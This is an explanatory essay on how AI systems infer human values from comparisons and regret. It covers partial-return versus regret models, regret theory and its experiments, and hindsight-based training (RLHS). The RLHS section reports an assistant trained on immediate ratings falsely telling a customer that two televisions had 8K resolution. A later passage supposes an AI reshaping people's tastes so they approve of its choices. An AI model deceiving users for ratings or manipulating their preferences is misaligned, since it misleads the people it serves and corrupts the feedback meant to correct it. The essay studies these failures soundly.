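The winner's segment is by far the best when segments are compared by partial return. The segment with no ticket is the best by technical regret, and the winner and the loser have equal regret because they made the same decision.

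Both ways of judging are sensible, and Knox and colleagues suspect that people can use either, depending on their training and how the question is put to them. But confusing the two leads to odd conclusions. Someone might prefer a segment in which a person buys no lottery ticket to one in which a person buys a ticket and wins, because buying a ticket is unwise. An AI that assumes partial return would infer that they dislike winning money. Someone else might prefer the winner's segment because they would like to be rich, and an AI that assumes technical regret would infer that they think lottery tickets are good value.

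A third model, change in expected return, adds the partial return to the improvement in prospects between the start and the end of the segment. It makes the same predictions as the regret model when the result of each action is certain, but it doesn't correct for luck, so in the lottery it favours the winner.

### What unlimited answers could reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable, meaning that if a person judges by technical regret and compares every possible pair of segments infinitely many times, the best-fitting reward function has the same optimal policies as the person's own. Technical regret cannot fall below zero, and only segments made up entirely of optimal actions reach zero. Those segments therefore rank above all the others, and together they show which actions are optimal in every state. The proof requires only that the person picks the segment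 with lower regret more than half the time and splits evenly when the two are equal, so it doesn't depend on the Boltzmann formula.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the AI has to know in advance that people judge by technical regret. Even with this guarantee, the AI might learn how to act in the environment it has seen without learning exactly what the person values, because two reward functions can have the same optimal policies in one environment and different ones in another.

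Partial return lacks even this guarantee in three settings, one of which is when people answer without error. Suppose a safe action brings a reward of 0, while a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is more than 10. But a person who always picks the higher partial return will rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so an AI cannot tell from their answers whether they should gamble.

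Random errors could help an AI infer the size of the prize, because people make fewer of them when the gap in reward is larger. But at β = 1, a person would mistakenly choose the safe segment over the winning one about once in 8,000 comparisons if the prize were 9, and once in 60,000 if it were 11. An AI would need an enormous number of answers to tell these apart. Knox and colleagues connect the problem to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which uses preferences between gambles to recover the sizes of the utilities. Someone who judges by technical regret is evaluating the gamble itself, so their answers reveal whether it is worth taking.

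Partial return also fails in tasks that can end sooner or later depending on what the person does. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step adds the same total to any two segments of equal length, so it doesn't change the predicted answers, but it can completely change what the AI should do. If the reward for each step in the grid were +1 instead of −1, the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues found this problem in their experiments, where partial return performed catastrophically without a workaround. One workaround is to include segments that reach the end early and count every step after the end as zero.

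In the last of the three settings, each segment contains only one action. Partial return is then the immediate reward, so nothing about the discount factor can be inferred from the answers, even though the best action can depend on it. In the original lunch example, a person with a discount factor of 0.9 should walk past the doughnut shop. With a factor of 0.5, the walk would be worth only −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, so they should stop for the doughnuts, which are worth 6. This setting matters because developers usually train language models on comparisons between single replies.

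### How people judged a delivery van

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either one ended the trip. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Knox and colleagues excluded people who had misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

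Average loss measures how well each model predicted the answers, and lower is better. Guessing has a loss of 0.69, partial return had 0.62 and technical regret had 0.57. A loss of 0.62 is equivalent to giving each actual answer a probability of about 54%, and 0.57 to about 57%. The regret model was better, but it still left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

A second test gives clearer evidence that people consider more than partial return. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more. The correlation was about 0.3 (p < 0.0001).

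Knox and colleagues also used each model to learn a reward function from the answers, and checked how well a van would do if it maximized that reward function. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The comparison gave the partial return model an advantage by including answers collected specifically to help it. Without those answers, it led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

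These results come from one small task whose reward function had six components. The regret model is also harder to use, because its predictions depend on optimal behaviour under the current estimate of the reward function, and that estimate keeps changing during training. To avoid solving the task again each time, Knox and colleagues worked out in advance where a fixed set of policies would lead, then used the best of those policies to approximate optimal behaviour. This was still slower than using partial return, and finding a suitable set of policies may be difficult in more complex tasks.

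### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by technical regret, it is surprising that training based on partial return works as well as it does. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. They begin with the advantage of an action, which is its technical regret with the sign reversed:

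A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. The preference formulas for partial return and technical regret are identical except that the first adds up rewards and the second adds up advantages. So if people judge by technical regret and the AI assumes partial return, the AI learns the advantage function and mistakes it for the reward function.

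This does little harm to the AI's behaviour. If the AI has learned the advantages exactly, the highest total it can collect from any state is zero, and it gets that total by always taking the best action. Its optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true rewards. The AI also doesn't need to plan, since it can take the action with the highest immediate score at each step. The discount factor therefore no longer matters, and for the same reason the AI found a good policy faster in simulations.

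The mistake matters more if we want to know what the person values. At the door of the doughnut shop, with a discount factor of 0.9, walking on has an advantage of 0 and stopping has an advantage of 6 − 8 = −2. An AI that mistook these advantages for rewards would correctly walk on, but it would infer that the person disliked doughnuts. If the café then closed, this AI would choose no lunch for the person over a doughnut, while an AI using the true rewards would send them to get a doughnut.

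Errors in the learned advantages can also affect whether the AI finishes its task. If the estimated advantage of the best action is slightly above zero in several states, and those actions form a loop, an AI that treats the estimates as rewards can keep circling to collect more and never finish. If every loop has a negative total, it will try to finish even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared this way of using the estimates with taking the action that has the highest estimate. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which method would do better. Adding segments that continue after the end of the task, with zero reward, brought the estimates for the best actions closer to zero.

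### A different reading of language-model training

Developers who use RLHF to train a chat system to produce high-scoring replies typically treat each reply as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. That is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because a reply also affects the rest of the conversation.

Knox and colleagues point out that the same procedure makes sense if people judge replies by technical regret. The score is then an advantage, which already accounts for the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct for any discount factor. They apply this reading, which leaves the program unchanged, to the methods behind ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2.

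Suppose a user's request is ambiguous, and one reply asks what they meant while another guesses. The question gives the user nothing yet but may lead to a much better answer on the next turn. Annotators who judge by technical regret would credit the question for this, while annotators who look only at what each reply provides would not. The delivery-van study supports the first possibility, but it used a driving task, and annotators may judge text differently.

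The regret model also allows a system to learn how to behave without first learning a reward function. In 2023, Joey Hejna and colleagues used it to derive contrastive preference learning, which learns a policy directly from people's comparisons. This avoids recomputing optimal behaviour whenever the reward estimate changes. The drawback for an AI trying to understand a person is that a policy specifies what to do without identifying the reward function that explains it.

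### Training people to answer as the model assumes

Most of the work so far tries to fit the model to the person. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead try to change how people express their preferences, without changing the preferences themselves, so that the answers fit whichever model the AI assumes.

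They tested three interventions in a similar delivery task. The first displayed each segment's partial return or technical regret on the screen. This wouldn't be possible in practice, because calculating those numbers requires the reward function that the AI is trying to learn. In the second, participants learned to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", and practised comparing segments with feedback. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for some participants and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for others.

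The table gives the percentage of answers that matched what an error-free version of each model would predict, first without the intervention and then with it.

| Intervention | Partial return | Technical regret |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same task | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new task | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Different question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

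Without any intervention, the regret model matched more answers than the partial return model in all four experiments, which supports the earlier finding. The interventions were much more effective at moving people towards partial return than towards regret, partly because people started further from partial return. Training people to use technical regret helped in the same task but not in a new one, a space-themed grid with different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. The participants who had learned to calculate technical regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge decisions by intuition instead.

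Another experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Neither new question significantly shifted people's answers towards the model it was meant to encourage. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to judge by change in expected return, but it shifted their answers significantly towards technical regret.

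Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment that displayed the numbers, which had about 40. The statistical tests treat every answer as independent even though each person gave up to 50, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded many people for failing comprehension checks, including 33 of 60 in the experiment that changed the question.

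Answers that fit the model better don't always produce a better reward function. In the same task, people trained in partial return matched that model much more closely than untrained people did, but the AI learned worse reward functions from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. People trained in partial return also agreed less with what they had been taught. Their average rating was 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant they always agreed, compared with 6.3 for people trained in technical regret.

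That disagreement would be a bigger problem outside the laboratory. In these experiments the researchers told people what everything was worth, so training could hardly change their values. Someone comparing medical advice or news articles has to rely on their own values, and training them to follow a rule they don't accept could hide those values from the AI. People also seem to adjust their answers for other reasons. Lauren Treiman and colleagues have found that people sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train an AI, because they want it to learn particular norms.

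One promising use of these interventions is to ask more than one question. In the lottery example, asking about outcomes shows that people would rather win than lose, and asking about decisions shows that they think buying a ticket is unwise. An AI that knew which question each answer was for could learn both the preference and the judgement.

### When people cannot recognise the best choice

The regret model assumes that people can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people are less likely to be able to do this when they lack expertise. They designed the delivery task so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to work out, and the regret model still did better than partial return. This suggests that the model can work despite some misjudgement, at least when the task is simple and people know the rewards.

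Misjudging the best route doesn't explain all the errors, however. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed participants the technical regret of each segment, about a quarter of the answers still didn't match the model. Those participants didn't have to work out the regret themselves, so they must have overlooked the numbers or cared about something else. Both teams also let participants answer "can't tell", but left those answers out of their analysis. An AI could use them to find the comparisons where people are least able to recognise a good decision.

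False beliefs are a more serious problem, because they can push all of a person's answers in the same direction. Suppose the lunch-goer compares a segment in which someone stops for doughnuts with one in which someone takes a step towards the café. The café always has free tables. Leaving out discounting, walking on is worth −1 + 10 = 9 and stopping is worth 6, so stopping has a technical regret of 3, and the regret model predicts that the lunch-goer will choose the step towards the café 95% of the time. But if they think there is only a 50% chance of a table, walking on seems worth −1 + 5 = 4 to them, and they will choose it only 12% of the time. An AI that assumed they knew about the tables would underestimate how much they value the café lunch, just as it would if it watched them act instead of asking them to compare segments.

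Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy propose a model that allows for this in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). They assume that people compare bootstrapped returns:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

Here V(end) is the reward the person expects after the segment, whether or not they are right. The difference between two bootstrapped returns goes into the Boltzmann formula as before. Marklund and Van Roy show that, under this model, an AI can still infer what a person wants, whatever the person believes about the future.

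One way to do this is to compare two segments that end in the same state. V(end) is then the same for both and cancels out, so the answer depends only on the rewards within the segments. The AI could show the lunch-goer a complete café lunch and a complete doughnut lunch, each ending back at the office. Their belief about free tables would no longer affect the comparison, because they could see that the person in the café segment got a table.

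*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model and emphasises that the model includes anticipated rewards as well as those within the segment. An AI that ignored anticipated rewards would see people choosing the step towards the café and conclude that they enjoyed walking along that street. Bootstrapped return avoids this mistake, but it only allows for false beliefs about what happens after the segment. If the lunch-goer wrongly imagines that the café's food is bland, they will undervalue the complete café lunch too, and the AI will infer that they don't want it.

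## Regret as a feeling: anticipated before a choice and felt after it

Technical regret doesn't depend on how anyone feels, but people also feel regret, and they often expect to feel it before they choose. If they choose cautiously because they dread regret, an AI that ignores this will misread their choices. The AI may also be able to learn which choices were mistakes from the regret people feel afterwards.

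### Regret theory

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a formal theory of anticipated regret in 1982, and David Bell published a similar one in the same year. In regret theory, a person imagines each state the world might turn out to be in and compares what the two options would give them there. They choose A over B when

sum over states of P(state) × Q(u(A) − u(B)) > 0

where u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of what A and B bring in that state. Q determines how much a difference counts. It is odd, meaning that Q(−x) = −Q(x), so falling short by some amount counts against an option exactly as much as being ahead by that amount counts for it. If Q were a straight line, the formula would give the same choices as expected utility. In regret theory Q is convex for gains, so large differences count for more than their share. A simple example is Q(x) = x², keeping the sign of x. A difference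 of 2 then counts four times as much as a difference of 1.

This is enough to explain Allais's puzzle. Count money in hundreds of dollars and suppose that utility is proportional to money. In the first choice, the gamble beats the certain $2400 by 1 with a probability of 33% and falls 24 short with a probability of 1%. The sum for the gamble is

0.33 × 1² − 0.01 × 24² = −5.4

so the person takes the certain money. In the second choice, they compare a 33% chance of $2500 with a 34% chance of $2400. If separate draws decide the two gambles, both win 11.2% of the time, only the $2500 gamble wins 21.8% of the time, and only the $2400 gamble wins 22.8% of the time. The sum for the $2500 gamble is

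0.112 × 1² + 0.218 × 25² − 0.228 × 24² = 5.0

so the person now takes the larger prize. Someone with the same utilities and a straight-line Q would gamble both times.

The second result depends on the separate draws. If a single draw from 100 numbered tickets instead settles both gambles, with both winning on 33 tickets and only the $2400 gamble winning on one other, the sum for the $2500 gamble is again −5.4. The person should then switch to the $2400 gamble, although the odds of each prize have not changed. Prospect theory values each gamble by itself, so it predicts no switch. An AI could therefore try to distinguish anticipated regret from distorted odds by changing which prizes come up together.

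### Preferences that go round in a circle

Regret theory also predicts something more surprising. Take three options whose results depend on three equally likely states, with the numbers giving utilities:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Every option offers the same odds of the same prizes, namely a one-in-three chance each of 0, 1 and 2. With Q(x) = x², keeping the sign, the comparisons are:

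- A against B: the differences are −1, −1 and 2, which gives ⅓ × (−1 − 1 + 4) = ⅔.
- B against C: the differences are −1, 2 and −1, which also gives ⅔.
- C against A: the differences are 2, −1 and −1, which gives ⅔ again.

So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In each pair, the preferred option is slightly worse in two states and much better in the third. Turning it down risks one large regret, which outweighs the two small regrets someone would risk by choosing it.

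No single utility function can reproduce these choices, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Adding random errors does not help. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(β(r(A) − r(B))). If we multiply those odds by the odds of B over C and of C over A, the rewards cancel and the product is 1, so the model cannot make all three choices more likely than not. An AI that fitted the Boltzmann model to a firm cycle would conclude that the three options are equally good and that the person picks at random. It would be right that the prizes are equally good, but it would predict each choice no better than chance.

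The usual objection to circular preferences is that a person who has them will pay for one swap after another until their money is gone. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extended the theory to choices among more than two options and showed that, in this version, a person with circular preferences does not keep swapping forever and cannot lose all their money this way. In the example above, a person who sees all three options together has no reason to rank one above the others, because each stands in the same relation to the other two.

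### Looking for the cycle in real choices

Some experiments in the 1990s found cycles about 20% of the time, more often in the direction regret theory predicts. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, pointed out that such experiments gave everyone the same options. The sums of money that should produce a cycle differ from person to person, so a standard set could easily miss people prone to cycles. They therefore measured the utilities of 54 students in Rotterdam and built a separate test for each.

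In the first stage, each student chose between gambles until the researchers had found a series of amounts, starting at €20, in which each step up added the same utility. The average amounts across students were €20, €33, €45.50, €60.90, €75.60 and €90.40.

The second stage measured Q. In one question, the first gamble paid the fifth amount in the series with a probability of ¾ and €20 otherwise. The second paid the fourth amount with a probability of ¾ and some sum z otherwise. The researchers adjusted z until the student found the gambles equally good. For someone who maximises expected utility, a one-step advantage with a probability of ¾ balances a three-step advantage with a probability of ¼, so z should be about €61. On average, the students needed only about €43. According to regret theory, this is because they paid disproportionate attention to the large difference in the less likely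 state. After excluding four students whose answers suggested confusion, Baillon and colleagues found that Q was convex for 35 of the remaining 50.

In the last stage, the students chose between two options at a time, drawn from 14 sets of three. For a student with average answers, one set contained €45.50 for certain, a lottery with equal chances of €20, €60.90 and €60.90, and a lottery with equal chances of €33, €33 and €75.60. Measured in steps of utility, these options differ from each other exactly as A, B and C do above.

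The students rarely produced cycles. Between 6% and 20% of them did, depending on the set, whereas random choices would have produced cycles 25% of the time. On average over the 14 sets, 4% of students cycled in the predicted direction and about 6% in the opposite one. Baillon and colleagues also simulated 120,000 people who followed regret theory with various amounts of error. These simulated people produced cycles more than 25% of the time in every version, and about half the time in the more realistic ones, so the test should have been able to detect the effect. Among students whose Q was clearly not a straight line, those with a more convex Q did produce more cycles in the predicted direction, which favours the theory, but none of them produced more than three.

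Prospect theory predicted the students' choices better. It can also explain the €43, because a person who underweights a ¾ chance will accept a smaller z. The same answers in the second stage could therefore come from someone who dreads regret or someone who misjudges probabilities, and only the test for cycles could distinguish them. An AI that fitted a convex Q to a person's choices would not have shown that regret caused them. The ticket test described above could also be biased, because showing the tickets could split one chance into two, and people tend to give a chance more weight when it is split. Baillon and colleagues avoided that effect by giving every option the same number of states.

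This is one experiment with students, who had a 10% chance of playing one of their choices for real money. It counts against the formula that compares options state by state, but people might fear regret in a way that doesn't lead to cycles.

### Fitting regret theory to one person at a time

A robot that works with a person may only need to predict their choices. Jiang and Wang (2018), in *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory*, considered a warehouse where a robot can pick up an object itself or call a human worker. The robot succeeds with probability p at no cost, but if it fails, it drops the object and causes damage d. The worker always succeeds, at a smaller cost h. The net advantage of letting the robot try is

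w(p) × Q(h) + (1 − w(p)) × Q(h − d)

where w(p) is the weight that the person gives to the probability p. The model therefore combines regret with the distorted odds of prospect theory.

To fit w and Q, Jiang and Wang asked 14 engineering students about 80 such choices each and excluded two students as outliers. The remaining 12 also answered ten more questions twice. The fitted models predicted 76.7% of those answers on average, while the students gave the same answer both times to only 71.7% of the questions. When a student answered consistently, the model was right 91.9% of the time. These models seem to predict people about as well as people's own earlier answers do, which is probably close to the best any model could do with such inconsistent answers.

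The study doesn't show that the students feared regret. Jiang and Wang did not compare the model with expected utility or prospect theory on the same answers, and a model with a flexible w and a flexible Q can fit many patterns. The students received a flat $10 whatever they chose. The screen also displayed the differences between the options' outcomes, which could push people towards thinking as regret theory describes. Jiang and Wang knew this, so they moved the comparison to the right-hand margin, where people look less.

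In *Respect Your Emotion*, Jiang and Wang (2019) then gave the model of one of these students to a simulated team of ten robots and a human operator. The robots searched 1,000 cells for 100 objects. At each cell, a robot could accept its own sensor's reading or join a queue for the operator, who never made mistakes.

The effect of regret is easiest to see with Q(x) = x², though the student's own Q had a different shape. Suppose a cell has a 10% chance of containing an object, the sensor is right 70% of the time, and it detects nothing. The chance that the robot has missed an object is then about 4.5%. A miss costs 30, so accepting the reading costs 1.36 on average, and calling the operator costs 1.5. A robot that minimises expected cost moves on. For a robot that uses regret theory, the sum for calling the operator is

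0.0455 × 28.5² − 0.9545 × 1.5² = 34.8

so it calls, because a miss would be so much worse than a wasted call. The opposite happens when a loss is likely and avoiding it is nearly as expensive. If a robot could pay 25 for certain to avoid a 90% chance of losing 30, the sum for paying is 0.9 × 5² − 0.1 × 25² = −40, so it takes the risk, although paying is cheaper on average.

The simulations showed both effects:

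| | Objects found | Calls to the operator | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sensors, cheap operator: regret theory | 100% | 970 | 385 |
| Good sensors, cheap operator: expected value | 66% | 349 | 168 |
| Poor sensors, costly operator: regret theory | 15% | 44 | 58 |
| Poor sensors, costly operator: expected value | 19% | 134 | 72 |

Jiang and Wang find this behaviour appealing because the robots rely freely on a fresh operator and ask less of a tired one. But they did not test it with a real operator, and a person who had to check 970 of 1,000 cells might not find it appealing. If finding every object matters that much, the designer could raise the penalty for a miss, and the robots would take more care without a model of regret. The case for the regret model is stronger if the robots are meant to act as this particular operator would.

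### Should an AI respect the fear of regret?

An AI that advises the person in Allais's puzzle has to decide what to do about their fear of regret. The gamble is worth $2409 on average, so the person gives up an average of $9 by taking the certain $2400. The AI could treat the $9 as the price of avoiding a real harm, or as a loss caused by a bias it should correct.

The argument for respecting it is that regret hurts. Bell suggested, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, that expected utility theory may appear to fail because money doesn't fully describe an outcome. Getting nothing after turning down $2400 feels different from getting nothing when no money was on offer. If the person would pay $900 to avoid that feeling, then a 1% chance of it costs them $9, and taking the certain money is sensible. The cycle can even be reasonable on this view, since having A after rejecting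 B feels different from having A after rejecting C.

Anticipated regret can also lead people to choose well. Jiang and Wang give the example of buying insurance. Earlier studies found that people who expect to regret not being vaccinated are more likely to get vaccinated. In *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions*, Charalambous (2025) simulated repeated epidemics in which people compared the payoffs of vaccinating and not vaccinating, with an extra term for regret. Moderate regret helped them learn from bad seasons, but strong regret made their choices unstable. The simulation didn't measure anyone's feelings, so it is evidence about the possible effects of regret, not about how strong regret should be.

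The argument for removing regret is that people may be wrong about how bad they will feel. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2004 that commuters who had just missed a train felt less regret than other passengers predicted they would feel in the same situation. If the person in Allais's puzzle pays $9 to avoid a chance of regret because they expect it to feel as bad as losing $900, but it would only feel as bad as losing $200, then they should pay only $2. Regret also depends on comparisons that don't change the person's circumstances. Someone with a good lunch has the same lunch whether or not they know that a better one was available.

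These answers conflict less than they appear to, because a good adviser could correct a person's forecast of regret and still count the regret they will actually feel. The AI could estimate that regret by asking people who have lost similar gambles. The remaining disagreement is about whether a feeling that rests on a mere comparison should count at all. We usually count disappointment and embarrassment when we advise a friend, so it would be odd to give regret no weight.

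If an AI counts regret as bad for a person, it must not use just any means to reduce it. Hiding how the rejected option turned out would spare the person some pain, but it would also take away information they need to choose better next time. A person might reasonably ask not to know, but the AI shouldn't decide that for them.

### Treating felt regret as evidence about values

Regret after a choice seems to come with a judgement that the choice was a mistake, which is the judgement an AI lacks. Armstrong proposed turning this into the normative assumption that people's feelings and expressions of regret carry information about their true reward function.

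His example is a person who has a 50% chance of receiving a sword and a 50% chance of receiving an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. A fully rational person who preferred the phone could say exactly the same things if they liked complaining about phones, even though the words suggest a preference for the sword. The person did nothing to affect which present they got, so their actions reveal only what they like to say. If the AI assumes that expressions of regret are correct, it can conclude that they prefer the sword.

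The AI can use this assumption in two ways. Take the lunch-goer who says after most doughnut lunches that they wish they had gone to the café. They may prefer the café and give in to temptation, or they may prefer doughnuts and enjoy grumbling, and the AI cannot tell which by observation. Suppose it would otherwise consider these explanations equally likely, but assumes that such regrets are four times as likely to be right as wrong. It can apply the assumption as an extra update when it hears the remark, which moves the odds from even to four to one in favour of the café. Or it can build the assumption into its prior, by giving four-to-one odds from the start to explanations in which such remarks are correct. Either way, it ends up 80% confident that the person prefers the café. Armstrong points out that one method may be much easier to compute than the other.

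The AI shouldn't multiply the odds by four again for every new remark. If the lunch-goer grumbles out of habit, they will grumble after every doughnut, so eight remarks may provide little more evidence than one.

If the AI assumes that the regrets are always right, it can rule out some of the degenerate explanations that fit the behaviour perfectly:

| Explanation | What the remark is | After the regret assumption |
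|---|---|---|
| Prefers the café but gives in to temptation | A correct judgement | Remains |
| Wants to do exactly what they do, including grumble | Something they wanted to say | Ruled out |
| Cares about nothing | A meaningless habit | Ruled out |
| Prefers the café, aims for whatever they want least, and tries to hide their preference | A failed lie | Remains |

The last explanation remains possible because under it the remark is true, even though the person meant to deceive. Armstrong found the same problem with the sword, where the person might want it and also want to lie about it, but fail badly at lying. This doesn't matter much for the choice of lunch, since the café is better under both remaining explanations, but it would matter if the AI used them to interpret the person's other choices.

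Armstrong suggests excluding the failed liar by letting the person influence what they get. If they try to get the sword and then say they wanted it, the simplest explanation is that they are rational in both what they do and what they say. An opponent could still claim that they are rational about presents and irrational about speech, or the other way round, but such planners are more complicated, so a preference for simple explanations finally helps, especially when the AI can repeat the experiment in different forms. For the lunch-goer, the AI could offer an order form the night before. If they choose the café then and regret the doughnuts when they give in, their plans and regrets agree, and only the choice at the door of the doughnut shop conflicts with them.

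### When felt regret misleads

Armstrong does not claim that the assumption is always right. Whether people mean what they say depends on the setting. For example, someone who has just received a present from a beloved but formal relative will probably not say that they wanted something else. Even sincere regret can be wrong in several ways that psychologists have studied.

People judge decisions by how they turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people rated a surgeon's decision to operate as worse if the patient died, even though the surgeon had the same information either way. Suppose the café is full on one day in ten, the lunch-goer goes hungry on those days, and we ignore the walk. Going to the café is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 6 for the doughnuts. But when the café is full, they will wish they had stopped for doughnuts. An AI that treated this regret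 as a judgement about the decision would recommend doughnuts, while one that treated it as a judgement about the outcome would correctly learn only that doughnuts are better than going hungry. So it is safer to use regret to learn how good each outcome is, and then use the probabilities to work out which decision was best.

Hindsight also makes events seem more predictable than they were, as Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975. The lunch-goer may say "I should have known it would be full" when they had no way of knowing. An AI that believed this would infer that they knew about the risk and went anyway, so it would overestimate how much they like the café. It could avoid this by asking them, before they set out, how likely they think they are to get a table.

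The strength of regret is a poor measure of how much someone has lost. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors who each missed out on $1,200. One had switched out of the better shares, while the other had considered switching into them but did nothing. Almost everyone expected the one who had switched to feel more regret. But Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found in the 1990s that people looking back over their lives tend to regret the things they didn't do. An AI that asked someone whether they regretted a risky career change might therefore get different answers after a week and after twenty years, and it would need a reason to prefer one of them.

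The absence of regret can also mislead. Someone who wrongly believes that the café is always full will never regret the doughnuts, and someone whose confirmation bias keeps them attached to a mediocre restaurant will never regret eating there. People only regret missing something if they know, or at least suspect, that they could have had it, so an AI that relied on regret alone would detect the fewest mistakes in the most misinformed people.

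The hardest cases are choices that change the person who looks back on them. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has discussed a teenager who has a child and later loves him so much that she can't wish she had waited. Her gladness is sincere and involves no factual mistake, but it doesn't show that having a child at that age was the better choice, because if she had waited, she would probably have loved a different child just as much. People can also come to despise an interest that once gave them a good life. An AI that treated later gladness as proof that a choice was good could justify almost any change that made people approve of it afterwards. For example, it could encourage the lunch-goer to become so fond of doughnuts that they no longer regretted eating them.

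### Training an AI on hindsight

Developers can use hindsight without solving all these problems if they choose cases where a simple fact settles whether the choice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this with a shopping assistant. They point out that in ordinary RLHF, people usually rate a conversation as soon as it ends, when they can only guess how their decision will turn out, and the AI has just influenced that guess. Training on such ratings rewards the AI for making people optimistic, whether or not the optimism is justified.

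Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating. After the conversation, a simulated customer makes a decision and a separate model generates the outcome, for instance whether the television they bought has the resolution they wanted. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is in whose beliefs determine the expected result:

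- Immediate rating: the average utility of the possible outcomes, according to what the person believes after the conversation.
- Hindsight rating: the average utility of the possible outcomes, according to a model that hasn't seen the conversation.

The assistant gains nothing by misleading the customer, because its words cannot change the second model's predictions. Those predictions may still be wrong, and the assistant will learn from the errors.

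Liang and colleagues trained small language models on 10,000 comparisons each for shopping, recommending restaurants and advising on courses. A larger language model played both the customer and the evaluator, so no training feedback came from people. In the shopping task, the customer had a requirement such as 8K resolution and could see only some facts about three products. The customer scored −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

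During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the customer's actual score fell below zero. In one conversation, this assistant claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The assistant trained with hindsight told the customer that none did. It also became somewhat more accurate outside shopping, scoring 0.50 on a set of tests for false statements, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

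The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the two shopping assistants. Each person received a requirement, asked the assistant about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it, and the researchers used the returns to calculate a regret rate.

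| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The delay matters because people were about equally satisfied with both assistants straight after the conversation (first row). Their immediate ratings could not have revealed that one assistant was giving much worse advice. The differences in the last three rows were all statistically significant.

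The results are good evidence that hindsight protects people from false promises, but weaker evidence about whether it reveals what people value. The researchers told each participant what to want, and whether the product met that requirement was a matter of fact, so participants' memories and changing tastes had little room to distort their answers. People who bought nothing learned no more about the products, so the study could not detect regret over missing a good one. That gap is significant because people tend to regret missed opportunities most in the long run.

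Simulation could help with bad luck. Someone who has just found the café full will rate it badly, but an evaluator who sees many simulated visits will see a table in most of them, and the average rating will reflect the odds of getting one. Simulation doesn't help with choices that change what people want. If the simulated customer comes to love whatever the assistant recommends, the hindsight ratings will be high, and training will reward the assistant for changing what the customer wants. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated consequences would need more adaptive simulation.

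### Asking about the regret itself

Armstrong says that regret is "kinda" a good guide to reward. A rule that regret is often correct helps a little if the AI also prefers simple explanations. But a list of every situation in which to trust regret would be so complicated that a preference for simplicity would no longer favour the right explanation, and the AI would again struggle to separate values from biases.

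He suggests asking people further questions about their regrets, such as whether a regret they expressed was likely to be genuine. The AI could ask the lunch-goer on a calm evening whether they really mean it when they say they should have gone to the café, and whether it was a mistake to try the café on the day it was full. Someone who answers yes to the first question and no to the second has told the AI to trust their regret about doughnuts and disregard their regret about bad luck. The AI can then apply that distinction to other choices without a complete theory of regret.

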